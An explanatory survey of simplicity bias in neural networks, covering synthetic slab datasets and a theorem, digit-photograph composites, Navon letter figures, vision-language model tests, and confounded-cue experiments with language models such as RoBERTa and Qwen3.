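Each example in the numerical sets is a list of numbers, usually 50, labeled +1 or −1. Each position in the list, or coordinate, is one cue. In a linear coordinate, positive examples take values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples take values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates the classes. In a slab coordinate, the classes alternate in $k$ separate bands.

A three-slab coordinate runs from −1 to 1. With the paper's default settings, the negative examples fill a middle band from about −0.27 to 0.27. The positive examples fill two outer bands, one from −1 to about −0.47 and the other from about 0.47 to 1. No single cut separates the classes. A classifier that cuts at 0.37 and labels everything above it positive misclassifies only the left-hand positives, so its accuracy is 75%. A second cut at −0.37 raises this to 100%.

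Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a cue as the smallest number of linear pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. A linear coordinate needs one piece and a $k$-slab coordinate needs $k-1$. This number depends only on the data, not on which cues networks prefer.

One of the training sets has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates. Another has one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates, and a third has only five-slab coordinates. In each set, all the coordinates are perfectly confounded.

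The design removes several other differences between the cues. Neighbouring bands of opposite classes are 0.2 apart in every coordinate, so the simple cue does not have a wider gap. In the five- and seven-slab coordinates, Shah and colleagues put fewer examples in the outermost bands so that both classes have the same variance. They also applied a random rotation to the whole list of numbers, so a network cannot find a cue in any single number. The bands still differ in width, because fitting more of them into the same range makes each one narrower. By the paper's formula, a band is 0.24 wide in a five-slab coordinate and about 0.11 in a seven-slab one.

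### Randomising one block

Shah and colleagues introduced a randomised test to find out which cues a network uses. They keep a test example's label but replace the values in one block of its coordinates with those of another example drawn at random. The block still looks normal but no longer predicts the label.

When the two classes are equally common, half of the replacements come from the right class by chance, so a network that uses only the randomised block scores 50%. If the network ignores that block, its score doesn't change.

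A score of 50% could also come from a network that the unfamiliar combination has simply confused, so the researchers randomise the simple block and the complex block in turn. They compare accuracy, AUC and logits. AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. Logits are the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities. They are the most sensitive of the three measures, because a cue could change the network's confidence without changing any answer. A network that relies only on the simple block should produce this pattern:

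| Randomised block | Accuracy | AUC | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 0.5 | 0.5 | shuffled across the two classes |
| complex | unchanged | unchanged | almost identical |

### One simple cue against 249 complex ones

The networks trained on the numerical sets matched this pattern almost exactly. Shah and colleagues tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks, and recurrent networks, which process the input as a sequence. Randomising the simple coordinate reduced AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while randomising all the complex coordinates together left it at 1.00. The fully connected networks' logits also hardly changed when the complex coordinates were randomised, so these networks were about as confident even when all 49 of those coordinates pointed to the opposite label.

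A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the simple coordinate even when the data had 249 complex coordinates.

The networks could have learned the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples without the simple coordinate. The result also held when the researchers changed the optimiser, activation function, regularisation and the size of the initial weights, which they varied by a factor of 100.

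Starting from a network that already used the complex cues weakened the bias toward the simpler cue. Shah and colleagues trained a network on seven-slab coordinates alone, replaced one coordinate that it did not use with a linear one, and continued training. The network still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear coordinate, which they suggest happened because its loss could still be reduced. When they mixed at least an equal share of random weights into the starting weights, the network ended up using only the linear coordinate. The cue a network uses can therefore depend on what it learned before, as well as on which cue is simpler.

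### The theorem

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. In the data for the theorem, the label $y$ and a random sign $\varepsilon$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$x_1 = y, \qquad x_2 = \frac{y+1}{2}\,\varepsilon, \qquad x_3,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The first coordinate is linear. The second is a three-slab coordinate with its bands shrunk to points: it is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1 for positive ones. The others are noise. The network has $h$ hidden units and computes

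$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{h} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}x_i\Big).$$

The output weights $v_j$ stay fixed at $+1/\sqrt{h}$ or $-1/\sqrt{h}$, and training changes only the $w_{ij}$, which start at random values with mean zero and variance $1/(dh\log^4 d)$. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$, which reaches zero once the network classifies an example correctly by a margin of 1. The theorem also assumes that there are at least on the order of $d^2$ training examples, that training takes a bounded number of large-batch steps, and that $d$ is large compared with $\sqrt{h}\log h$.

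Under these assumptions, with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows, the test error tends to zero and the weights satisfy

$$|w_{1j}| = \frac{2}{\sqrt{h}}\Big(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dh}\,\log d}\Big), \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dh}\,\log d}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The weights on the linear coordinate are thus larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{d}$, and the network in effect ignores the slab.

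The slab coordinate gives almost no signal at the start of training. In the linear coordinate, $y x_1 = 1$ for every example, so every example that activates a hidden unit moves its weight on that coordinate in the same direction. In the slab coordinate, negative examples have the value 0 and don't affect the weight. Positive examples have the value +1 as often as −1, so their effects nearly cancel unless the unit responds much more to one of these values than to the other, which requires a slab weight that is already large.

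Meanwhile, the linear weight grows to about $t\eta v_j/2$ after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, and $yf(x)$ is then about $t\eta/4$ for every example. At roughly $t = 4/\eta$, the network classifies every example correctly with the full margin. The loss is then zero, and training stops before the slab weight has grown.

This argument explains why a network uses a linear cue rather than a slab, but not why it uses a five-slab cue rather than a seven-slab one. The five-slab and seven-slab cues are both symmetric around zero, so the early pushes cancel in both.

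The theorem also does not fully separate simplicity from the size of the gap between classes. In its data, the classes are 2 apart in the linear coordinate and only 1 apart in the slab. Shah and colleagues state that the result still holds when the linear gap is much smaller, and their experiments with equal gaps support this. The theorem applies only to very large $d$. The proof requires $d \ge \exp((8c_n/\eta)^2)$ with $c_n$ above 14, which for a step size of 1 or less means more than $10^{5500}$ coordinates. Proofs of this kind rarely have tight constants, but the evidence for lists of 50 numbers comes from the experiments.

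Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to a much wider class of data. The coordinates of the data are independent given the label, exactly one is linearly separable, and any number of others can be predictive in a non-linear way. They prove that if an infinitely wide network converges, the final network uses only the linear coordinate, so the result covers the end of training as well as the beginning. However, they require a margin of at least 1 in the linear coordinate. The values of the other coordinates must include 0 for the negative class and ±1 for the positive class, so the linear cue again has the wider gap.

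Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop the requirement for a linear cue. They prove that when the initial weights are small, the hidden units that matter soon line up with a few directions. The data determine these directions, and widening the network does not add more. For data with an XOR pattern, they also show that the network keeps only these directions however long training continues, assuming that a four-unit network behaves in a certain way. They support this assumption with simulations and partial proofs.

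### A digit above a photograph

For the picture version, Shah and colleagues combined MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every image in one class has a digit 0 above a car, and every image in the other has a digit 1 above a truck. The researchers padded each digit with black from 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32 and copied it into three colour channels to match the photographs. The joined image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. The training set has 50,000 such images and the test set 10,000. (The black border and the digit's fixed position are themselves differences between the cues.)

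Randomising the digits reduced AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53, about chance level, in the four standard image networks trained (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). Randomising the photographs left AUC at 1.00 and barely changed the logits. Changing the digits to 1 and 4, or the photographs to aeroplanes and ships, gave similar results.

As a further check, the researchers looked for a single small perturbation that would change a network's answers when added to any image. For DenseNet-121, 99.3% of this perturbation fell on the digit's pixels.

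The photographs contained plenty of usable information, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone, but the digits allowed nearly perfect accuracy. A network that uses only one half of each image therefore does better on new images by using the digit. Even so, it is surprising that the networks took nothing from the photograph, even as a supplement. The numerical sets are stronger evidence of a preference for simplicity, because their complex cues alone supported 100% accuracy. The definition of simplicity based on counting linear pieces also applies only to the numerical sets. Shah and colleagues treat digits as the counterpart of the linear coordinate and photographs as the counterpart of slabs, but did not count linear pieces for either.

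Morwani and colleagues found slightly less extreme reliance with a different method. They passed the joined images through a fixed ResNet-50, pretrained on a large photograph collection, and trained a small network on its output. They then looked for a single direction in this output that determined the answer, and swapped everything outside that direction between images. Accuracy fell from 99.69% to 94.15% and the logits changed by 39%, so the other directions still had some influence. In a second training regime, where the weights barely move, keeping two directions left accuracy at 99.45%, but the logits still changed by 25%. A direction in the ResNet's output need not correspond to the digit, so these figures measure how few directions the small network uses rather than which half of the image it uses.

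### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained networks, so it could combine several cues. Shah and colleagues found that this happens only when the cues are equally simple. On the set whose coordinates are all five-slab, networks with different random starting weights used different coordinates. With a small training set, each network was about 75% accurate. Combining five networks raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and combining ten raised it by about 20.

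When one coordinate was simpler than the rest, every network used it, even when it was unreliable. The networks then made the same mistakes, and combining them did not help. The random seed affected which cue a network used only when the cues were equally simple.

To make two networks differ more, Morwani and colleagues removed the input directions that the first network used, then trained the second. They prove that, in their numerical model, the second network uses only the other coordinates. On the joined images, the correlation between the two networks' logits within each class was 78.74% with this method, compared with 99.76% for two networks trained independently.

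Adversarial training alters each training input, within a fixed size limit, in the way that most increases the loss. This favors networks that keep examples far from the decision boundary. Shah and colleagues tested it on inputs with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab coordinates, this time giving the seven-slab coordinates three times the margin of the five-slab ones. A network that used only the five-slab coordinates could withstand perturbations up to 0.30, and one that used all 20 coordinates, up to about 0.62.

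At perturbation budgets up to 0.25, a network with two layers of 1,000 units resisted every perturbation by combining several five-slab coordinates and ignored the seven-slab ones. Adversarial training had made the network use more simple cues, but no complex ones. At budgets of 0.30 and above, where the network would have needed the complex cues, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%, so the experiment can't show which cues a successfully trained network would use at those budgets.

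On the joined images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to at least 98%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs, but their table gives accuracies of about 0.5 with the photographs randomised, which would mean that the networks depended on them. The column probably shows the results of randomising the digits instead, because it gives the same figures for ordinary training, where the other tests found no effect of the photographs.

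### Digits, clothing and ten classes

Later researchers call these joined images "dominoes", and have used different halves to vary the gap in difficulty between them. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the digits 0 and 1 on top and put one of three pairs underneath: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. They labelled the test images by the lower half and measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of top and bottom. When the halves always agreed in training, a ResNet-20 got 0% on its worst combination in all three sets. The network therefore relied entirely on the top digit even when the lower half was simpler than a photograph, although information about the lower digits and clothing could still be read from its activations. When 1% or 5% of the training images had mismatched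 halves, the networks learned to use the lower half much better.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) uses four blocks instead of two. Each image combines a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph, and every block predicts the label. To rank the blocks by difficulty, the experimenters trained the same network four times, each time randomising all but one block. The handwritten digits were easiest, followed by the house numbers, the clothing and the photographs. A network trained on all four blocks used only the handwritten digit. Because the ranking comes from training the network, it measures availability, unlike the number of linear pieces.

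Versions with ten classes pair each digit with its own class of photograph. The tests in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) keep one half of each image informative and, as their names suggest, replace the other with an average image. Tsoy and Konstantinov instead paired the halves at random in the test set, and a ResNet-18 chose the digit's class about 99% of the time. Random pairing is a stricter test with ten classes than with two, because nine in ten pairs are conflict images, compared with half.

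### When the simple cue is not enough

In all of these sets, the simple cue alone determines the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed this by pairing each digit with two classes of photograph. The digit 1 appeared with cars and cats, the digit 2 appeared with dogs and trucks, and the label matched the photograph. The digit alone therefore only narrowed the label to two possibilities. Du also put the digit in a fourth colour channel, added to the photograph's three, so the two overlapped instead of occupying separate parts of the image.

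A network could have ignored the digit and still fitted every training image. Du's ResNet-18 used the digit to choose a pair of labels and the photograph to choose within the pair. In tests with all combinations of digit and photograph, it classified 99.73% of images with the digit 1 as a car or a cat. It classified 99% of the dogs with that digit as cats. Its overall accuracy was about 49%, but its mistakes show that it had learned a good deal about the photographs.

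Du measured this with a score for how consistently a network uses the complex cue within the labels that the simple cue allows. The score runs from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect consistency, and the network scored 93.65%. When Du made the digit sufficient again, by using four digits and labelling the images by digit, the score dropped to 0.93% and the network was 99.24% accurate.

Du then added a simpler cue, a black square with one white corner. In this three-level set, each of two corner positions went with two digits, and each of the four digits went with two classes of photograph, giving eight labels. The network narrowed down the labels first by corner, then by digit, and finally by photograph. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers behaved similarly. The network therefore ignored the photographs completely in the original joined images only because the digit was enough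 to determine the label. A network can learn a harder cue alongside an easier one when the easier one leaves some labels undecided.

Networks also did not rely entirely on one cue when both cues were parts of a realistic scene. Kirichenko and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and removed every training image in which bird and background disagreed. They scored one network by bird and another by background. Either network would score close to zero on conflicting images if it used only the other cue, but on the worst combination of bird and background, the scores were 38.4% by bird and 36.1% by background.

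With the mismatched images removed, the two tasks have the same training labels, so both scores should apply to the same kind of network. Judging by these scores, it followed the bird in about 38% of one type of conflict image and about 64% of the other. Unlike the ResNet-20 trained on dominoes, these networks were pretrained on a large photograph collection, so their reliance on both cues could come from that pretraining as well as from the more equal difficulty of the cues.

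## Large letters made of small letters

Handwritten digits and photographs differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference makes a network prefer the digits. In 1977 the psychologist David Navon designed a figure whose two cues are much more alike. It is a large letter built from small copies of a letter, such as an H made of S's. Psychologists call the large letter the global level and the small letters the local level. If the large and small letters differ, the figure is a conflict image.

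Navon wanted to know whether people take in a scene piece by piece or all at once. He asked participants to identify either the large letter or the small letters and ignore the other. According to *Navon’s classical paradigm concerning local and global processing*, people responded faster to the large letter, and a conflicting large letter slowed their responses to the small letters, while conflicting small letters did not slow their responses to the large one. These two effects together are known as global precedence. Navon took them as evidence that people must process the whole before they can analyse the details.

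Navon's participants knew which letter to report, so his results measure speed and interference. Global precedence therefore doesn't predict which letter a person would rely on after perfectly confounded training, and it is only a loose standard for judging networks.

*Global interference during early visual processing* lists conditions that can weaken or even reverse the effect, including the spacing of the small letters, the size of the figure in the visual field and how long it stays on screen. *Sampling Capacity Underlies Individual Differences in Human Associative Learning* used large letters 55 mm high and small letters of about 5 mm. The paper's reason for this size is that very small figures might give everyone a global advantage and very large ones a local advantage.

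### How closely the two cues match

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, chose Navon figures because the two cues, the large letter and the small letters that form it, are built from the same elements and differ only in scale. Both cues can take the same 26 letter shapes, and the lowest error a perfect classifier could reach is the same for both.

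The match is still imperfect, because the large letter appears once and the small letter appears a dozen times or more. A network that misreads one small letter can still use the other copies. Cropping the image can cut off part of the large letter while leaving many small ones whole.

Large letters also differ from one another. If they are all built from the same number of small letters, some have sparser strokes than others. *Navon letters and composite faces* took this approach, using 18 copies for both H and S. *Forest Before Trees* notes that dense strokes make the large letter easier to process, while sparse strokes make the small ones easier. Most experimenters let the number of copies vary instead. In one such set, the H had 12 copies and the S had 14, and people identified the large H faster than the large S. Varying the number also gives a network another cue, since an H with fewer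 copies has fewer pixels in the letter colour.

Shrinking a figure makes its small letters illegible before its large one. If a figure has the 55-to-5 proportions above and its large letter fills the image, each small letter is about 20 pixels high at 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks. At 32 pixels, the width of the joined digit-and-photograph images, each small letter is about 3 pixels high and illegible. A network that answers with the large letter at that size has shown no preference, because it could read only the large letter.

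### Networks trained to read one of the letters

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith paired each of the 26 large letters with each of the 25 other letters as the small letter. They drew each pair in five positions, which gave $26 \times 25 \times 5 = 3{,}250$ images, and rotated each image by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction.

They then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 separately to name the large letter and to name the small letter. As with the coloured objects, they validated each network on unfamiliar values of the irrelevant cue, which here were three letters held out of training at the other level. Each training set had 2,875 images and each validation set had 375.

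Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. BagNet-17, which classifies from patches of 17 by 17 pixels and ignores how they are arranged, did worse on the large letter. This suggests that the large-letter task requires combining information across the image.

Hermann and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other image sets in which shape and texture conflict. One contains stylised images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The other contains photographs with 19 kinds of added noise or distortion, where the object counts as the shape and the noise or distortion as the texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 could learn to classify these images by shape too. But nobody knows how much shape or texture information can be recovered from either set, so the researchers consider the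 comparison between classifying by shape and by texture most reliable for the letters.

These results contrast with the behaviour of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hermann and colleagues tested those networks on the stylised images but not on the letters. They calculated the shape-bias ratio, the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 19.5%, so it mostly followed texture. They concluded that this preference comes from training on ImageNet rather than the architecture.

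Further experiments support a large role for the training images. When the researchers distorted the colours of the photographs, added blur and noise, cropped them less severely and trained for longer, the ratio rose to 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing the convolutions with attention hardly changed the ratio (20.2%, against 23.2% for a matched network). Shape could still be decoded from networks that preferred texture. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a linear decoder identified the shape of stylised images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%.

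The letter experiment supports this conclusion less strongly. Each network was trained with labels for either the large letter or the small ones, so the experiment measured how available each letter is when it is the only useful cue. A network that can learn either letter might still rely much more on one when both predict the label. The "texture" in these figures is also a set of letters, which has little in common with fur or bark.

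### What the networks store

Hermann and Lampinen used a modified version of the figures in which the large letter and the small letters rotate independently. In the original, both have the same tilt, so a network could use the angle of one to help read the other. The modified set also has 3,250 images.

Both letters were already decodable from untrained networks. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, decoding accuracy was above 60% for each letter, compared with 4.3% for guessing among 23 letters. In an untrained ResNet-50, it was about 25%. As with the coloured objects, training made the letter that the network learned to name more decodable and the other letter less decodable.

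The large and small letters were uncorrelated in this training, except that they were never the same letter, and only one of them determined the label. Hermann and Lampinen confounded cues only in their coloured objects, so their letter results show what happens to a cue that is irrelevant to the task, not to one that is redundant.

They also compared networks from different training runs by checking whether the same pairs of images produced similar activations in each. Two networks trained on the small letter resembled each other much less than two trained on the large letter. In their other experiments, networks trained on easier cues resembled each other more, so this result hints that the large letter is easier. AlexNet learned the large letter faster, which also suggests this.

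Training on photographs seems to push networks towards the small elements. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* measured this in VGG-16, a convolutional network, using large shapes made of small shapes. The measure is

$$\frac{d_{\text{global}} - d_{\text{local}}}{d_{\text{global}} + d_{\text{local}}},$$

where $d_{\text{global}}$ is the average distance between the network's activations for two figures that differ only in the large shape, and $d_{\text{local}}$ is the same for figures that differ only in the small shapes. A positive value means that changing the large shape has more effect. With random weights, the network had a clear global advantage. After training on ImageNet, it had a slight global advantage in the early layers and a strong local advantage in the later ones. One suggested reason is that ImageNet has many similar categories, including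 90 of dogs, which a network can separate only by their details.

The result for random weights should be treated with some caution. In another experiment in the study, the random network's activations for any two natural images were almost identical in a late layer, with an average correlation of 0.98. If the same is true of the figures, the measure compares two tiny distances, and dividing by their sum hides how small they are.

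### The closest experiment to a confounded one

No published study seems to train networks on Navon figures whose large and small letters are perfectly confounded. Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou came close in *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet18 and InceptionV3 networks on 3,000 images of plain circles and squares, then tested the networks on 4,152 figures in which a large circle or square consists of small circles or squares.

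Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) point out in *TopoPerception* that the curvature of a short piece of outline is enough to tell a circle from a square. Overall form and local curvature were therefore confounded in the training images, so a plain circle doesn't establish which one the network should classify by. The compound figures partly separate the two features.

ResNet18 scored 85.24% when the small shapes defined the right answer and 53.65% when the large shape did. There are only two possible answers, so each answer to a conflict figure is right for exactly one level, and the two scores would add up to 100% if the test set contained only conflict figures. The actual scores add up to about 139%, so the test set must also contain figures with the same shape at both levels.

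The preference on conflict figures can be estimated from these scores. Let $m$ be the share of matching figures, $a$ the accuracy on them, and $p$ the share of conflict figures that the network classifies by the small shapes. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{small}} = ma + (1-m)p, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{large}} = ma + (1-m)(1-p).$$

If half of the figures match, as they would with equal numbers of the four combinations, the results are as follows:

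| Network | Accuracy by small shapes | Accuracy by large shape | Estimated share of conflict figures classified by small shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.24% | 53.65% | 82% |
| InceptionV3 | 75.6% | 62.15% | 63% |
| Network with a blurring filter | 56.42% | 86.28% | 20% |

Rezvani and colleagues designed the third network to capture global form. It filters out fine detail and then applies two convolutional layers. This blurring may have made the small shapes hard to read, which would explain the network's preference for the large shape. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blurring, because the other two networks were much deeper and had been pretrained.

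### How to run the missing experiment

A diagonal training set could use 13 letters only as large letters and the other 13 only as small ones. Each large letter would have a fixed small partner, and each pair would have its own label. A second run would swap the two groups. This design would be cleaner than a diagonal set of the 26 combinations that Hermann and colleagues removed, such as an A made of A's. A network trained on those could learn to detect an A of any size, and the two cues would then share one detector.

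Thirteen pairs in five positions give only 65 images, so the experimenter would need many versions of each pair, with independent rotations and varied sizes. A hundred versions per pair would give 1,300. The conflict images would combine the large letter of one pair with the small letter of another, giving $13 \times 12 = 156$ combinations. For each, the experimenter would record whether the network gave the large letter's label, the small letter's label or neither.

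Before interpreting the network's answers, the experimenter would have to check that it can learn each letter when the other varies freely, at the same image size. It would also help to test images with only one cue, using a large letter made of plain dots and small letters arranged in a filled square. BagNet-17 would be a useful comparison because it should rely mainly on the small letters. If the test failed to show this, the test would be suspect.

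The most informative experiment would repeat the training with small letters of different sizes. If networks switched from the large letter to the small ones as the small ones grew from, say, 8 to 30 pixels, their choice would depend on legibility rather than on a general preference for wholes or parts. In the existing evidence, networks trained only on the figures learn the large letter at least as easily as the small ones, while networks pretrained on photographs lean towards small elements. Running the experiment with both kinds of network would also test whether this pattern holds.

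### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested them on Navon's letters, but several have tested related abilities.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether such models can perceive the overall structure of an image. They generated patterns that differ in topological properties, such as connectedness, which can't be determined from any small part of the image. On the easiest level, with 300 patterns on a 29 by 29 grid, seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 12% and 33.3%. Two of the five answer options were never correct, so guessing gives 20%, or 33.3% for a model that avoids those two. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test has no competing local answer, so it measures whether models fail to perceive the whole, not whether they prefer the parts.

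Other tests use characters that a viewer has to assemble from smaller elements. Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025), in *HueManity*, drew letters and digits as patterns of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness. Models read plainly drawn characters accurately but struggled with the dot patterns. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using activations from the whole image could barely identify Latin letters, scoring 0.555 where chance is 0.5. The classifier did better when it used only the parts of the image that contained the letter, so some of the information was present but diluted.

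Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, conflicting cues by showing it colour words printed in a different colour. CLIP picked the right word for 97.8% of these images but the right ink colour for only about 20%. When the researchers scrambled the letters into nonwords, about 78% of its answers matched the ink, so the readable word had been overriding the colour. In a Navon figure, the large and small shapes are both letters, so a preference for text over colour would favour neither.

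The wording of the question would also matter in a Navon test. Qwen2-VL, which answers in text, named the ink colour correctly in 60.0% of conflict images when Teker and colleagues simply asked for it, but in 31.1% when a longer instruction also told it to ignore the word. With other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Asking only "What letter is this?" would let the model answer with either the large or the small letter, while asking for each separately would show whether it can read both.

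## The same design in text for language models

Experimenters can also build diagonal training sets from text, because many properties of a sentence could predict its label, from the words it contains to its grammatical structure. Most of the image networks described so far started from random weights, but a language model normally goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the same model on a specific task.

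Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) to find out whether pretraining makes a model favour grammatical cues over superficial ones. In one of its tasks, the linguistic cue is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface cue is whether the sentence contains the word "the":

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
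|---|---|---|---|
| training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

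Both training sentences contain an "-ing" verb, so a model that uses the linguistic cue has to work out which verb is the main one, not just look for the ending.

MSGS has 20 such tasks, one for each pairing of four linguistic cues with five surface cues. The other linguistic cues are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, and the control construction (in "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the eager one and the sleeper, unlike in "Sue is likely to sleep"). The other surface cues are whether the sentence starts with "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence is longer than a certain length, and whether it is capitalised like a title.

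The test sentences come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar sentence pattern. But this makes some mistakes hard to interpret. In the training pair above, the main verb is also the first verb, while in the test pair it is the last. On both test sentences, a model that learned to check the first verb would give the same answer as one that looked for "the". MSGS therefore also includes sentences from the test templates in which the two cues agree, so that looking for "the" gives the right answers and checking the first verb gives the wrong ones.

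Warstadt and colleagues score each model by the Matthews correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels on the conflict sentences. If $a$ and $b$ are the model's accuracies on the positive and negative sentences, and the two kinds are equally common, the score is

$$\frac{a+b-1}{\sqrt{1-(a-b)^2}}.$$

The score is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic cue and −1 for one that always follows the surface cue. A score of 0 could mean that the model is guessing or that it follows each cue half of the time.

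### How much pretraining it takes

Warstadt and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained 12 versions from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

They first fine-tuned every model on each cue alone. Most models learned most cues almost perfectly, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the control construction. They excluded from their overall results any run whose model had scored below 0.7 on either cue alone.

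When the cues were perfectly confounded, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface cue. Only RoBERTa-base used the linguistic cue with any regularity, and it still often used the surface cue. The models needed far more pretraining text to favour linguistic cues than to be able to learn them.

The result also depended on which cues were paired. Title-style capitals were the hardest surface cue to override, followed by the presence of "the" and word order. Sentence length was such a weak cue that most models preferred the linguistic one.

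RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually relied on the linguistic cue rather than "the". *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that learning to fill in hidden words makes a model less dependent on single-word cues. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models that relied on "the" learned the same way from less text.

The models differed in more than the amount of training text. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news, web pages and stories, while the other 12 had only Wikipedia and self-published books. The models trained on 1 million words were smaller than the rest (45 million parameters instead of 125 million). The cleanest comparison is therefore among the models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words, but all of these favoured surface cues when the confounding was perfect.

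### A few disambiguating sentences

To compare models that favoured the same kind of cue, Warstadt and colleagues measured how easily they could change the learned rule. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with conflict sentences labelled by the linguistic cue. In each group of models, the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule at a different point:

| Words of pretraining | Conflict sentences needed, out of 10,000 |
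|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | already near the change with none |

These figures summarise all 20 tasks, but results for individual pairs of features differed. When the irregular verb was paired with title-style capitals, RoBERTa-base needed 10 conflict sentences, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The test sentences used different templates from the training and conflict sentences, so the models had learned more than a list of exceptions.

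An instruction can also change what a model learns from confounded text. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews, using a training set in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4. A mention of ambiance didn't determine the exact score, but the model still lost accuracy on reviews where the correlation was reversed. Most of the loss disappeared when the training prompts included an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. This may be because the instruction already accounted for the correlation, so training did less to teach it as a general rule.

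*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment (2026)* made a fully diagonal set from the same collection by keeping only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't. This gave 4,038 training examples and left 4,279 conflicting reviews for testing. The model learned to predict that a review was positive when it mentioned ambiance, even though the sentiment of the text would have fit the training data equally well.

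### Thirty-seven cues in a current model

The LessWrong forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* has the largest comparison of confounded text cues. It covers 37 two-valued cues, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false claims. For one pair of cues, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, answering X for Spanish prose and Y for English code.

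Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended values of both cues. Both classes covered the same topics, so a model could not use topic to predict the label. The researchers built 663 of the 666 possible pairs of cues. They trained on each pair twice, the second time with the pairing reversed (for example, English code against Spanish prose), for 1,326 contests in all.

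They measured each contest by the average log-odds $D_{AB}$ with which the model followed cue $A$ rather than cue $B$ on the conflict passages. A log-odds of 5, for example, means odds of about 148 to 1. They then gave every cue a single strength $s$, chosen so that

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Strengths fitted to all the other pairs predicted the winner of the left-out pair 92.4% of the time. Brown and Young's scores for goal objects worked similarly, and about as well.

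Some of the strongest cues ran through the whole passage, such as the language or the replacement of letters with digits ("l33t"). Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the model read an unemotional passage about tides driven by clockwork engines under the Atlantic, in which every sentence was false. It labelled the passage "not emotional" with odds of about 270 to 1. Harmfulness became a stronger cue in a model with 27 billion parameters, but the other safety-related cues improved less.

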